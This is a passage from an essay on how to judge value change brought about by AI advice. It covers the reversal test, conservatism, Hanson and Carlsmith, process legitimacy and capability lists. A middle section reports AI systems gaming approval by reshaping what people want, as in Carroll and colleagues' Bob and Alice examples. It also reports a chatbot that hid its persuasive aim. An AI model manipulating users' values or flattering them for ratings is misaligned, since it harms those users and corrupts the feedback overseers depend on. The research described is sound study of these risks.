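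People who have accepted AI advice can fail the test too. If people in a society at 60% think that 50% and 70% would both be worse, they need to explain why, just as people at 5% who reject both 3% and 7% do. They may have a good explanation, since the best share could well rise as AI advice improves. But the test gives an outsider some reason to doubt both their contentment and their grandparents' alarm.

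Critics who think people already take too much advice from AI easily pass the reversal test, because they would welcome people taking less. Bostrom and Ord say something similar about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement. Sandel seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so his view may pass too.

### Four ways to defend the present level

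Bostrom and Ord consider four arguments someone might offer to meet the test. They reject all four when applied to intelligence, but the arguments might be stronger when applied to AI advice.

The first argument is from evolutionary adaptation. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed much worse sizes. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this works for intelligence, since conditions have changed. For example, a sweet tooth helped people when food was scarce but harms them now that it is plentiful, and bigger brains once needed energy that our ancestors couldn't spare. Evolution also favours reproduction, which isn't the same as living well. A cultural version might support the custom of asking friends and relatives for advice, since it has lasted so long. But it can't support a 5% share of advice from AI, which is too new for selection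 to have shaped it.

Transition costs are sometimes a better defence of the status quo. If everyone became four inches taller, people would need new clothes, buildings and vehicles, and would gain little. Bostrom and Ord accept that this could justify leaving height alone. They think the costs of raising intelligence would come once, while the benefits would last. Moving to AI advice would probably cost little at first, because most people already have a phone. Going back could cost much more if a society had stopped training counsellors. So transition costs may be a stronger reason to keep AI advice than to keep the customs it replaces.

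The argument from risk is that a change might turn out very badly. Bostrom and Ord reply that it might also turn out very well, and that uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or humour. This example is less decisive than it looks, since people in some pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as those in industrial ones.

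For AI, risk is probably the critics' best argument. If people's loss of influence raised the chance of mass destitution from 1% to 10%, as in the earlier example, the extra 9 percentage points would outweigh a guaranteed benefit whenever destitution was more than about 11 times as bad as the benefit was good. Most people would think it far worse than that. But Bostrom and Ord also point out that greater intelligence could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, and the same may be true of AI, so the argument requires evidence about both kinds of risk.

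Person-affecting ethics is the view that what matters is benefiting people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. It implies that there may be no moral reason to create cleverer people, or to turn ourselves into very different ones. Bostrom and Ord answer that nobody would eat lead paint to become less intelligent. If a small loss of intelligence would be bad for us, a small gain should be good, unless someone can explain why not. They add that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Applied to values, the person-affecting view would give special weight to people alive now who would hate to see their values disappear. Their interests would be a reason to slow the change, but that reason would weaken as they died.

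### The double reversal test

These arguments often weigh costs against benefits by intuition, which status quo bias can distort. Bostrom and Ord therefore offer a second test. Suppose a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Nearly everyone would want people to take it. Many years later the poison begins to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Yet the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so opponents of enhancement should accept the therapy in that case too.

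In the story, "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence, which the therapy protects, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which people protect by leaving the water alone. Someone who wants to keep the present level should be willing both to use the therapy and to put the poison back later. The test also takes account of transition costs and risk, because anyone who would refuse to put the poison back has presumably already considered them.

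The double reversal test can support opposite policies on AI advice. Suppose the share is 20%, and an epidemic that keeps people at home threatens to raise it to 30%. The government pays for human counsellors, which holds the share at 20%. When the epidemic ends, the share will fall to 10% unless the government closes the service. Many people would keep it open. By the test's reasoning, they should also support paying for counsellors today, without an epidemic, to cut the share to 10%.

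Now suppose an electricity shortage threatens to cut the share to 10%, and the government keeps it at 20% by funding a free AI adviser. When the shortage ends, the share will rise to 30%. Many people would keep this service too, so by the same reasoning they should support raising the share today. Anyone who would keep both services seems to think 10% and 30% are both better than 20%, which is as strange as thinking both are worse.

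People probably value the services themselves and don't have a firm view about the share. Intelligence doesn't cause this problem, because few people would want to cancel out a natural rise in it. Once the story has removed their attachment to the present, nearly everyone agrees which direction is better. They may not agree about AI advice, even without that attachment.

### Values that don't fit on a scale

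Both tests need a quantity that can go up or down. The share of advice that comes from AI is one, but the tests are harder to apply to human influence. Before AI existed, human influence relative to AI was already at its maximum, so it could not increase. Similarly, someone who objects to lead in drinking water doesn't have to consider whether less than zero would be better, and it is no coincidence that the best level, zero, is at the end of the scale.

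However, a critic can't assume that the same is true of influence. AI systems already filter people's email, so a small reversal is possible today, but few people would want to go back to sorting out the spam themselves. People who reject that reversal can still oppose handing court cases over to AI, but they need to say what makes court cases different from spam filtering.

Many value changes have no opposite. If honour itself changed when duelling ended, as Appiah argues, it isn't clear what a change in the opposite direction would have been. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, made the related objection in *If and Then* (2007) that Bostrom and Ord treat a human being as a collection of parameters that someone could optimise one at a time, without regard to history. He also thought the reversal test offers a false choice between believing human nature is already perfect and supporting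 enhancement.

Even if values did fit on a scale, people would have a special reason to think their own were best. Suppose a society gives honesty 60% of the weight and kindness 40% when the two conflict. Its members would probably regard a society with a 50–50 split as too ready to lie, and one with a 70–30 split as too harsh. It is no coincidence that they reject both changes, because they are judging by their own 60–40 split. A later society with a 50–50 split could reject changes in either direction for the same reason. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar exception for equality. If someone is exactly as well off as the average person, any change in that person's welfare makes society less equal.

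Members of both societies could meet the test by saying that they have the right values. Applying the test can still remind them that other generations were equally confident, but they can't use it to determine which generation was right. This is the sceptic's problem again, because each society would judge by its own values.

Nordmann's other main complaint was that Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on the wrong people. They ask people to justify their lack of enthusiasm for a technology that may never exist, whereas people who wanted action on global warming had to produce evidence that it was happening. Nordmann compared this to creationists who say that biologists must either prove evolution beyond doubt or accept creationism as an equal. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, rejects the comparison because biologists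 have overwhelming evidence for evolution and opponents of enhancement have nothing similar. The complaint is weak against a test of AI advice, which millions of people already use. It applies better to forecasts about societies run mostly by AI, but then the people giving the warning need to produce evidence.

Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes, that they missed one way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think. Clarke found no published work in which a philosopher had applied the double reversal test, although Christian Weidemann had criticised it in a 2009 chapter on biases in applied ethics.

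### Keeping what exists

Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to prefer what already exists. Nebel explains the views of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen using the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. A reader who thought the new children made up for the old ones would have misunderstood what it is to love a child.

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. They can also value it because of its special relation to them. Cohen also argues that people must accept some things as given. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that the bias isn't absolute, so a big enough improvement can outweigh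 it.

If Cohen is right, the reversal test is easier to pass. Nebel's example is someone who opposes both higher and lower intelligence because either change would damage existing ways of life. This person has a reason to prefer the present level even if it isn't a local optimum by any other measure. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, had already developed Cohen's remarks into an argument about enhancement. They suspected that Cohen's view was itself a case of status quo bias. Nebel agrees that it is, but thinks the bias is rational in that case.

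Conservatism doesn't support preserving something merely because it exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any costs or accidents. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left isn't valuable in itself. Conservatism also doesn't support keeping injustice or harm, which Nebel thinks usually matter more than preserving valuable things.

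Other philosophers explain the same intuitions differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who care only about producing the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases, because something's history can make it more valuable. An old cathedral would then be worth more than a better-built copy, and preferring it would require no special bias. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points instead to the pain people feel when they lose things they are attached to, including things of fairly neutral value. If that pain were the only reason to keep a custom, such as asking friends for moral advice, the reason would disappear once everyone alive had grown up without the custom.

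Nebel applies Cohen's principle to practices, traditions, cultures and institutions as well as to objects and people. Asking friends for moral advice is a practice, so if it is valuable, people have some reason to keep it even if AI advice would be slightly better.

It is less clear that the principle covers values themselves. A belief that people should work out moral questions for themselves isn't valuable just because someone holds it. An admirer of duelling could have said that the honour code was a valuable tradition that Britain should preserve. Nebel could answer that the code was harmful, but the admirer would have disagreed. To apply the principle to a value, people first have to decide whether the value is good, which was the original dispute.

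The principle also favours whatever exists at the time. Nebel argues that it may be rational to prefer one thing while it exists and to prefer its replacement once that exists. The people in the imagined society could then be right to resist the spread of AI advice, and their grandchildren could be right to resist giving it up. This differs from a shifting baseline because neither generation needs to be mistaken about how much has changed. Conservatism can explain why the grandparents had something to regret even if the society became better overall, but it can't show that the grandchildren should give up AI advice.

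### Fear of descendants with different values

Cohen's idea of accepting some things as given could also apply to the values of future people. Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI comes from an unwillingness to accept those values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that culture can shape people in very different ways, and that cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change. He also assumes that these rates will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI. Some of them may be alive at the same time as us and more powerful than we are.

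Hanson compares this with the fear that a single AI will rapidly improve itself, take over and kill everyone. The differences are that the AI's makers use "metal and math" instead of raising children, that the change is faster, and that a single AI is less likely to respect the property of people it no longer needs. Hanson doubts that the first difference matters much. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson attributes the fear partly to prejudice against machine minds and partly to fear of change.

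He also suspects that people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If those changes were progress, they may have happened partly because our ancestors didn't foresee them. This complicates the case for helping people notice value changes early, because those people might stop good changes as well as bad ones.

Hanson's later essay *AI is Acceleration* adds that descendants have always changed their values against their ancestors' wishes and eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with them. To prevent this, ancestors would need unprecedented power over their descendants. Hanson does worry about cultural drift, but claims that AI speeds up a problem we already had.

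This is a good point about reference states. As with dynamic B0, the comparison should be with the values people would have come to hold without AI, not with those of 2020. If values would have moved almost as far anyway, AI is responsible for only a small part of the change.

But it doesn't follow that people should worry less. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, divides Hanson's argument into two claims: that AIs will be more like us than many people fear, and that future humans will be less like us than many people expect. Carlsmith finds the first claim poorly supported. Companies may train AIs to fit into a human economy without giving them human-like values. Laws may also stop protecting people if AIs hold most of the real power. And some differences, such as a willingness to murder, are worth fearing, and it isn't prejudice to fear them.

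Hanson (2025) extends the comparison in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. As Hanson summarises it, they argue that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will later want, so a powerful AI will probably want something that leads it to kill us. Hanson objects that this would apply to any descendants whom selection or training had changed. Yet we don't usually expect our great-grandchildren to kill everyone weaker than themselves. One reply is that AI might change much faster. Hanson answers that human culture can change quickly too, and that the time a change takes may matter less than how much the people or AIs involved experience during it.

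Carlsmith finds the second claim, about future humans, more interesting. If future people would create a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to try to influence their values, whether or not AI is involved. Hanson's comparison could therefore make people more worried about human descendants rather than less worried about AI.

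Hanson might reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because almost anyone would be glad that the process that created them hadn't created someone else. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't controlled our values. If Aristotle could have come to understand why slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

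That test separates changes that earlier people could have learned to accept from changes they could not. Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with most past changes in values, which would make the second kind more common. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. Nobody can interview the Greeks, and people who try to imagine what they would say may find it hard to leave out their own opinions.

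Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about control. Trying to influence future values needn't mean freezing them in place, since people can leave room for progress that they would approve of on reflection. Affecting which people come into existence isn't brainwashing. But Carlsmith says training an AI raises more serious worries about brainwashing, because developers don't create its mind from scratch. The discomfort grows if value is so fragile that even small differences in values could lead to a worthless future, because people who believed that would have a reason to control their descendants very tightly.

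The reversal test works better on the speed of value change than on the values themselves, because speed can go up or down. Suppose someone thinks AI will make values change too fast. We can ask them whether it would have been better if values had changed at half the speed since 1800. Many people would say no, because slavery might then have lasted longer. Someone who objects to both faster and slower change needs a reason to think the present speed is about right. One possible reason is that people need time to argue about a change before the next one arrives. That would justify a limit on speed, but probably not a limit at exactly the present speed.

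### A bias towards the new

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement can accuse its supporters of the opposite mistake. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, observes that optimism and pessimism about new technology both rest on scarce evidence. *Biases in bioethics* lists both progress bias and status quo bias among the urges to act that people feel even when the prospects are poor. The two may well coexist in the same profession. In a survey described in *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making*, leading health information professionals named the biases they saw most often in their colleagues. Status quo bias came first and a bias towards novelty came third.

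The reversal test can be adapted to detect a bias toward change. If someone thinks that a rise and a fall would both be improvements, they should explain why the present level is worse than the levels on either side of it. Such low points are as rare as local optima. But this version would identify very few AI enthusiasts, because most want change in only one direction. Someone who wants more AI advice just because it is new would pass both versions of the test.

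A better check is to imagine that the new option had come first. Nebel similarly suggests that we have good evidence of status quo bias if someone would stop preferring an option on learning that it wasn't the status quo. Suppose that people had always taken 60% of their moral advice from AI, and a company now proposed replacing most of it with conversations between friends. Someone who opposes the rise of AI advice today and would also oppose the company's proposal may be attached to the status quo, while someone who would be excited by both changes may be attached to novelty.

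Many people would give the same answer whichever option came first. Some would prefer advice from friends in both cases because they think people should work out moral questions together, while others would prefer advice from AI because they think it is better. Neither group would be biased towards the old or the new, but they would still disagree about whether the society had declined.

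## Judging a value change by how it came about

People who disagree about whether a value change was for the better may still agree on whether it came about fairly, just as someone can expect an election's winner to govern badly and still accept that the vote was fair. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore propose judging the process instead of the values it produced. A change is suspect if it came through deception, manipulation or dependence, and acceptable if it came through reasons that the person could inspect and endorse.

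The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann applies this idea to AI in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values change. Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

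Ammann illustrates the legitimacy of value change with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommendation algorithm offers and becomes obsessed with jazz. Nothing is wrong with loving jazz, so any objection must be to how the change happened. Ammann asks how far each person determined the change themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have, Elsa mostly couldn't, and Finley is somewhere in between.

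This standard favours neither old values nor new ones, so it avoids the charge of status quo bias. An AI that kept people's values unchanged could be as objectionable as one that changed them. Ammann gives the example of an AI that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria. A human recruiter might realise from an unusual candidate that the criteria were too narrow, but the AI would reject the candidate before anyone could learn this.

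Whether a value change is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is good. Ammann considers a button that would magically turn everyone against war, and thinks that pressing it would be illegitimate unless the change somehow left people in control of their own values. Many people would press it anyway. Ammann accepts that the criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, but thinks that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

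### AI systems that can change what people want

An AI that tries to satisfy people can succeed by giving them what they want or by changing what they want to something easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, an AI takes a series of actions and a fixed reward function scores each one. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The same action can then score well under one state's reward function and badly under another's, so someone has to decide which to use.

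In one of their examples, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. Suppose that doing nothing would score zero, and that the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment. If it shows him conspiracy theories for H steps, the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

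An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although nobody told it to. The total would be −100H by Bob's original values, so the AI should leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no plan is best under every set of values Bob could come to hold. They compare eight ways of choosing a plan and find a flaw in each.

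| What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Scores by the person's values at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy. |
| Scores by the person's final values | The AI may change people in any way that wins their approval. |
| Scores by the person's initial values | The AI can lock those values in, or pursue a goal the person has come to hate. |
| Scores by the values the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those values, and may still influence them badly. |
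| Scores at each moment, without altering how the person's values develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing. |
| The score for the next step only | The AI may offer clickbait, and is less capable. |
| Scores by one set of values chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them. |
| Only plans that every possible set of values rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only such plan. |

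Carroll and colleagues judge how far an AI has influenced someone by comparing that person's values with the values they would have developed without the AI. Those hypothetical values are the same kind of reference state as dynamic B0 in fisheries, and are just as hard to observe.

Carroll and colleagues' most important result for the process proposal came from keeping the mathematics of Bob's case and changing the story. In some versions, the influence seemed welcome. For example, the same scores could describe someone who hates exercise until a coach gets them into it. A complete record of what people wanted before and after a change may therefore not show whether the change was legitimate. An observer also needs to know how the AI brought it about, and the model can't directly represent people's preferences about that. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the transitions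 between values as well as the outcomes.

### Moral advice in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, looked for unhealthy influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. A small AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, hand over their value judgements, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on their values.

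Severe cases were rare. The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two risks were severe less often, but each still was in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates depended heavily on the subject. At least one risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

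These figures describe the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that no such distortion occurred, because the classifier processed only one conversation at a time, and someone whose values had shifted gradually would be unlikely to mention it. The researchers also had no confirmed example to test this part of the classifier on.

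As a check on Claude's main ratings, one person read 50 conversations and gave 350 ratings. Claude gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower where users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly because the classifier looked for regret as one of the signs.

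The criteria separate distorted value judgements from moral learning mainly by who does the judging. If someone asks what a good person would do about a friend in an abusive relationship, and Claude asks about their concerns and works out an answer with them, the conversation counts as learning. If someone is torn between art and engineering, and Claude confidently tells them that their parents are right about engineering, the risk of distortion is moderate. The risk is severe if a user asks dozens of times whether they are a good person, or says they trust Claude's moral judgement more than their own.

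These criteria measure how much users delegate their judgement more than how much their values change. A user could ask for forty verdicts and leave with the same values, and a clever series of open questions could change someone's values without raising the score. A conversation in which Claude mostly agrees with a user's existing moral judgement also counts as harmless, even if the judgement is cruel.

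The researchers wrote the criteria, Claude applied them, and one person checked a sample, but nobody asked the users. The criteria rest on the view that people must discover their values for themselves, which the researchers compare to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's approach. Someone who believes that moral wisdom comes from submitting to a good teacher could see virtue in some conversations that Claude rated severe. The researchers accept that deference can be appropriate, as when children defer to their parents, but a transcript rarely shows whether deference fits a person's deeper values.

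A rule about which processes are good is therefore also a standard of evaluation, and AI could change people's attitudes to it. However, some parts of the rule are much less controversial than others. Hardly anyone wants to be lied to about things that matter to them, whereas people disagree about how much to depend on an adviser. This makes objections to AI that deceives people easier to defend than objections to AI that people rely on too much.

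### Experiments on moral persuasion

The Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues comes closer to showing that a chatbot can influence people's values, towards either strictness or leniency. Each participant had eight five-minute conversations, four with the persuasive chatbot and four with another that discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the acts again two weeks later.

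Teng and colleagues report the size of the shifts as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.8 is large. Straight after the conversations, d was 1.58 for the shift towards strictness and 0.74 for leniency. Two weeks later, it was 1.04 for leniency, while for strictness it was 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the main text. The strictness figures come from only 26 people, because the chatbot argued for strictness only when someone's first rating was at or below the midpoint. Teng and colleagues say the effects strengthened over time, but the ratings after two weeks didn't differ significantly from those straight after the conversations. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently.

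The persuasive chatbot concealed its aim, which counts against the shifts in either direction, but its arguments may have been good. The other chatbot didn't discuss morality, so the experiment can't show whether the persuasive one influenced people more than a five-minute argument with a friend would have.

It is also unclear how much the participants noticed. Their ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were didn't differ significantly, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. It would have been better to ask the participants directly whether they had noticed.

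The closest thing to a replication is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which reports two studies of how LLMs influence people's moral inclinations. Both randomly assigned participants to conditions, and the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The researchers didn't examine which kinds of people are easiest to influence.

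Writing tools can shift opinions even when nobody is debating. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Teng and colleagues cite a newer experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after an explicit warning about the bias. If that result holds up, telling people about an influence isn't enough to let them resist it, and a process standard that requires only that people had the relevant information would be too weak.

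People's moral judgements also change when no AI is trying to persuade them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same case came up again within about two weeks, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to adopt a simpler rule over time, and others to answer partly at random. Keswani and colleagues think that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. But they found that choices alone reveal little about why people changed their answers, the same difficulty that Bob's case raised in theory.

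### Asking people whether they approve

Asking people afterwards whether they approve has the same weakness here as it did with nudges, because Elsa is probably glad that she loves jazz. In a subtler case from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Developers trained the AI to maximise her later satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up contented and unhealthy, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues compare this scoring to a common method of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers. A chatbot can earn better ratings by flattering people as well as by being useful.

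Some evidence suggests that people's approval is unreliable. Most of the users in *Who's in Charge?* who had apparently adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs went on believing them. An outsider can at least check such beliefs against the facts. Many values can't be checked in a similar way, but that is hardly a reason to trust people's approval more.

In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed a stricter test, which is whether people would have resisted the process that gave them a desire if they had paid attention to it while able to reflect properly. Researchers could try something similar after an experiment like the one in Hong Kong by showing participants the chatbot's instructions, letting them reread the conversations and asking for new ratings. If the ratings returned to their original level, that would suggest that the participants didn't endorse the influence.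 If they stayed at their level after the conversations, the result would be harder to interpret, because the participants might have found the arguments convincing or might be unable to shake off the influence. To help separate these explanations, researchers could have a second group read the same arguments in an openly labelled list. If that group's ratings changed just as much, the arguments were probably responsible.

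Even a perfect version of this test would rely on values that people hadn't chosen. Children learn to be honest long before they can assess the reasons for it. If a value were legitimate only when someone had chosen it for themselves from the start, nobody's values would qualify. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and mentions parenting and education as cases that still need work. It is sensible to distinguish parents who teach honesty and later welcome questions about it from a cult that punishes doubt. Both shape people who didn't choose the process, but only the parents leave their children able to reconsider.

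### Good values by bad means, and the reverse

Many welcome changes would do badly on a strict process test. If Appiah is right, duelling ended partly because it came to look ridiculous, and ridicule isn't a reason that a duellist could have inspected and endorsed. After the Rwandan genocide, a charity broadcast a radio soap opera to promote reconciliation. Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) found that it changed what listeners thought was socially acceptable but had much less effect on their personal beliefs. Its makers used entertainment to try to change attitudes, which many people would call propaganda if they disliked the message.

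Open argument has also spread terrible ideas. In the early twentieth century, scientists and reformers in Britain and the United States argued for eugenics in journals, universities and public lectures. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Defenders of the process standard can reply that much of the evidence was bad and that the people at risk of sterilisation had little say in the debate. Both points are true, but if defenders look for flaws in the process only when they dislike the result, they are judging the change by its content.

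Whether a value change came about legitimately therefore doesn't settle whether it is progress or decline, but it still matters as evidence. If people came to approve of AI advice because a company manipulated them, their approval is weak evidence that the advice is good. A critic can point this out without assuming that the earlier values were right, which helps in answering the sceptic.

### Fair steps to an outcome nobody chose

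A series of changes can also be fair at every step and still lead to an outcome that almost nobody wanted. Suppose ten people get moral advice from their friends. The advice is worth 59 points to the first person, 63 to the second, and so on in steps of four up to 95 for the tenth. Advice from an AI is worth 60 to everyone. Each time someone switches to the AI, the other people's friends get less practice, and their advice loses 5 points of value.

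The first person switches because 60 is better than 59. That lowers the value of friends' advice to the second person from 63 to 58, so they switch too. For the third person, it falls from 67 to 57, and eventually everyone has switched. The average value of the advice has dropped from 77 to 60. One person has gained one point, and the other nine are worse off. Yet nobody lied to them, and each had a good reason for switching that they could have explained to anyone.

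Gradual disempowerment could happen in much the same way, through competition. Checking each person's choices for deception or manipulation could miss the entire process.

Ammann's question about whether people could have changed course is more useful here if applied to the group as well as to each person. The ten people could have stopped the slide by agreeing at the start to keep asking their friends, but they would have needed to foresee the total effect and have some way of holding each other to the agreement. A whole society would find both much harder, and its members would also have to decide how many objectors should be enough to stop a change.

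## Capability lists and overlapping consensus as baselines

A fair process can still leave people worse off, as it did the ten people who stopped asking their friends for advice, so critics of AI also need a way to judge outcomes. People's satisfaction is a poor guide if they have adapted to having less. The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture, looks instead at what people have a real opportunity to do or be, such as taking part in politics or being well nourished.

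Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the example of Gandhi, who fasted to protest British rule in India. He was as hungry as a famine victim, but he could have eaten. Capabilities also differ from resources. A wheelchair user may need more money than most people to get around equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* stresses that people vary in how well they can turn resources into real opportunities.

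Suppose residents stop attending their town's council meetings because AI systems run the town well. A satisfaction survey would show no problem. Someone using the capability approach would ask whether a resident who did attend could still change a decision. If so, the residents have an opportunity they choose not to use, as Gandhi did when he fasted. Otherwise, they have lost a capability, even if none of them minds.

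Capabilities don't cover everything that matters about freedom. Sen imagines that Natasha wants to go out for the evening and the authorities order her to go out. She does what she would have chosen, but someone else has made the decision. An AI could likewise give a town exactly the roads and schools its residents would have voted for, and they could still object that nobody had asked them.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objection

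Anyone who uses the approach has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: good health, food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from violence, and choice about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind freely, with an adequate education.
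5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and forming attachments to people and things.
6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and thinking critically about how to live.
7. Affiliation: living with other people, caring about them, and having equal dignity.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying leisure.
10. Control over one's environment: effective political participation, and equal rights to hold property and seek work.

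A society that doesn't guarantee everyone all ten capabilities, up to some threshold, falls short of full justice however rich it is. It can't make up for too little of one by providing more of another. The list therefore gives a critic grounds to object to a society in which people grow rich while AI systems make the decisions. But the objection depends on how the list is worded, since people could still have an equal right to seek work even if AI did every job.

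Sen refuses to draw up one list for every purpose. A study of hunger needs a different list from a study of human rights, and conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic schooling and health, but by 2005 internet access mattered too. Public debate can also bring out capabilities that theorists have missed. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles. Sen accepts lists but objects to a final one that theorists choose without public discussion.

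Nussbaum replies that freedom in general is too vague a goal. Some freedoms are trivial, and others, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are bad. If girls' education matters, it matters even in a country where people don't value it. Reformers such as Martin Luther King could justify their demands long before most people accepted them.

Nussbaum and Sen differ little in practice, because she describes her list as open to revision and he calls it extremely useful for setting out minimal rights. But revision makes the list harder to use for detecting a decline. Debate can remove capabilities as well as add them, and people who are used to AI making their decisions may see little reason to keep practical reason on the list. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* raises a related worry, that the approach sometimes depends on what people desire, in which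 case adaptation could distort it too. One precaution would be to keep applying the old list alongside the new one, much as the World Bank kept its older poverty estimates available.

### Ways of choosing a list

Robeyns (2017) argues in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* that critics who wanted Sen to provide a single list of capabilities often confused the general capability approach with particular theories built on it. The approach has too many uses for one list, but a theory of justice or a measure of poverty needs its own. In Robeyns's reading, Sen wants the people affected by a policy to help choose the capabilities used to judge it.

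In earlier work on gender inequality, Robeyns asked researchers to state their list of capabilities openly, justify how they arrived at it, and draw up an ideal version before cutting it down to fit the data. The ideal version is important for studies of AI because statistical offices count deaths and years of schooling but rarely measure practical reason, so researchers who started from existing data would probably leave it out.

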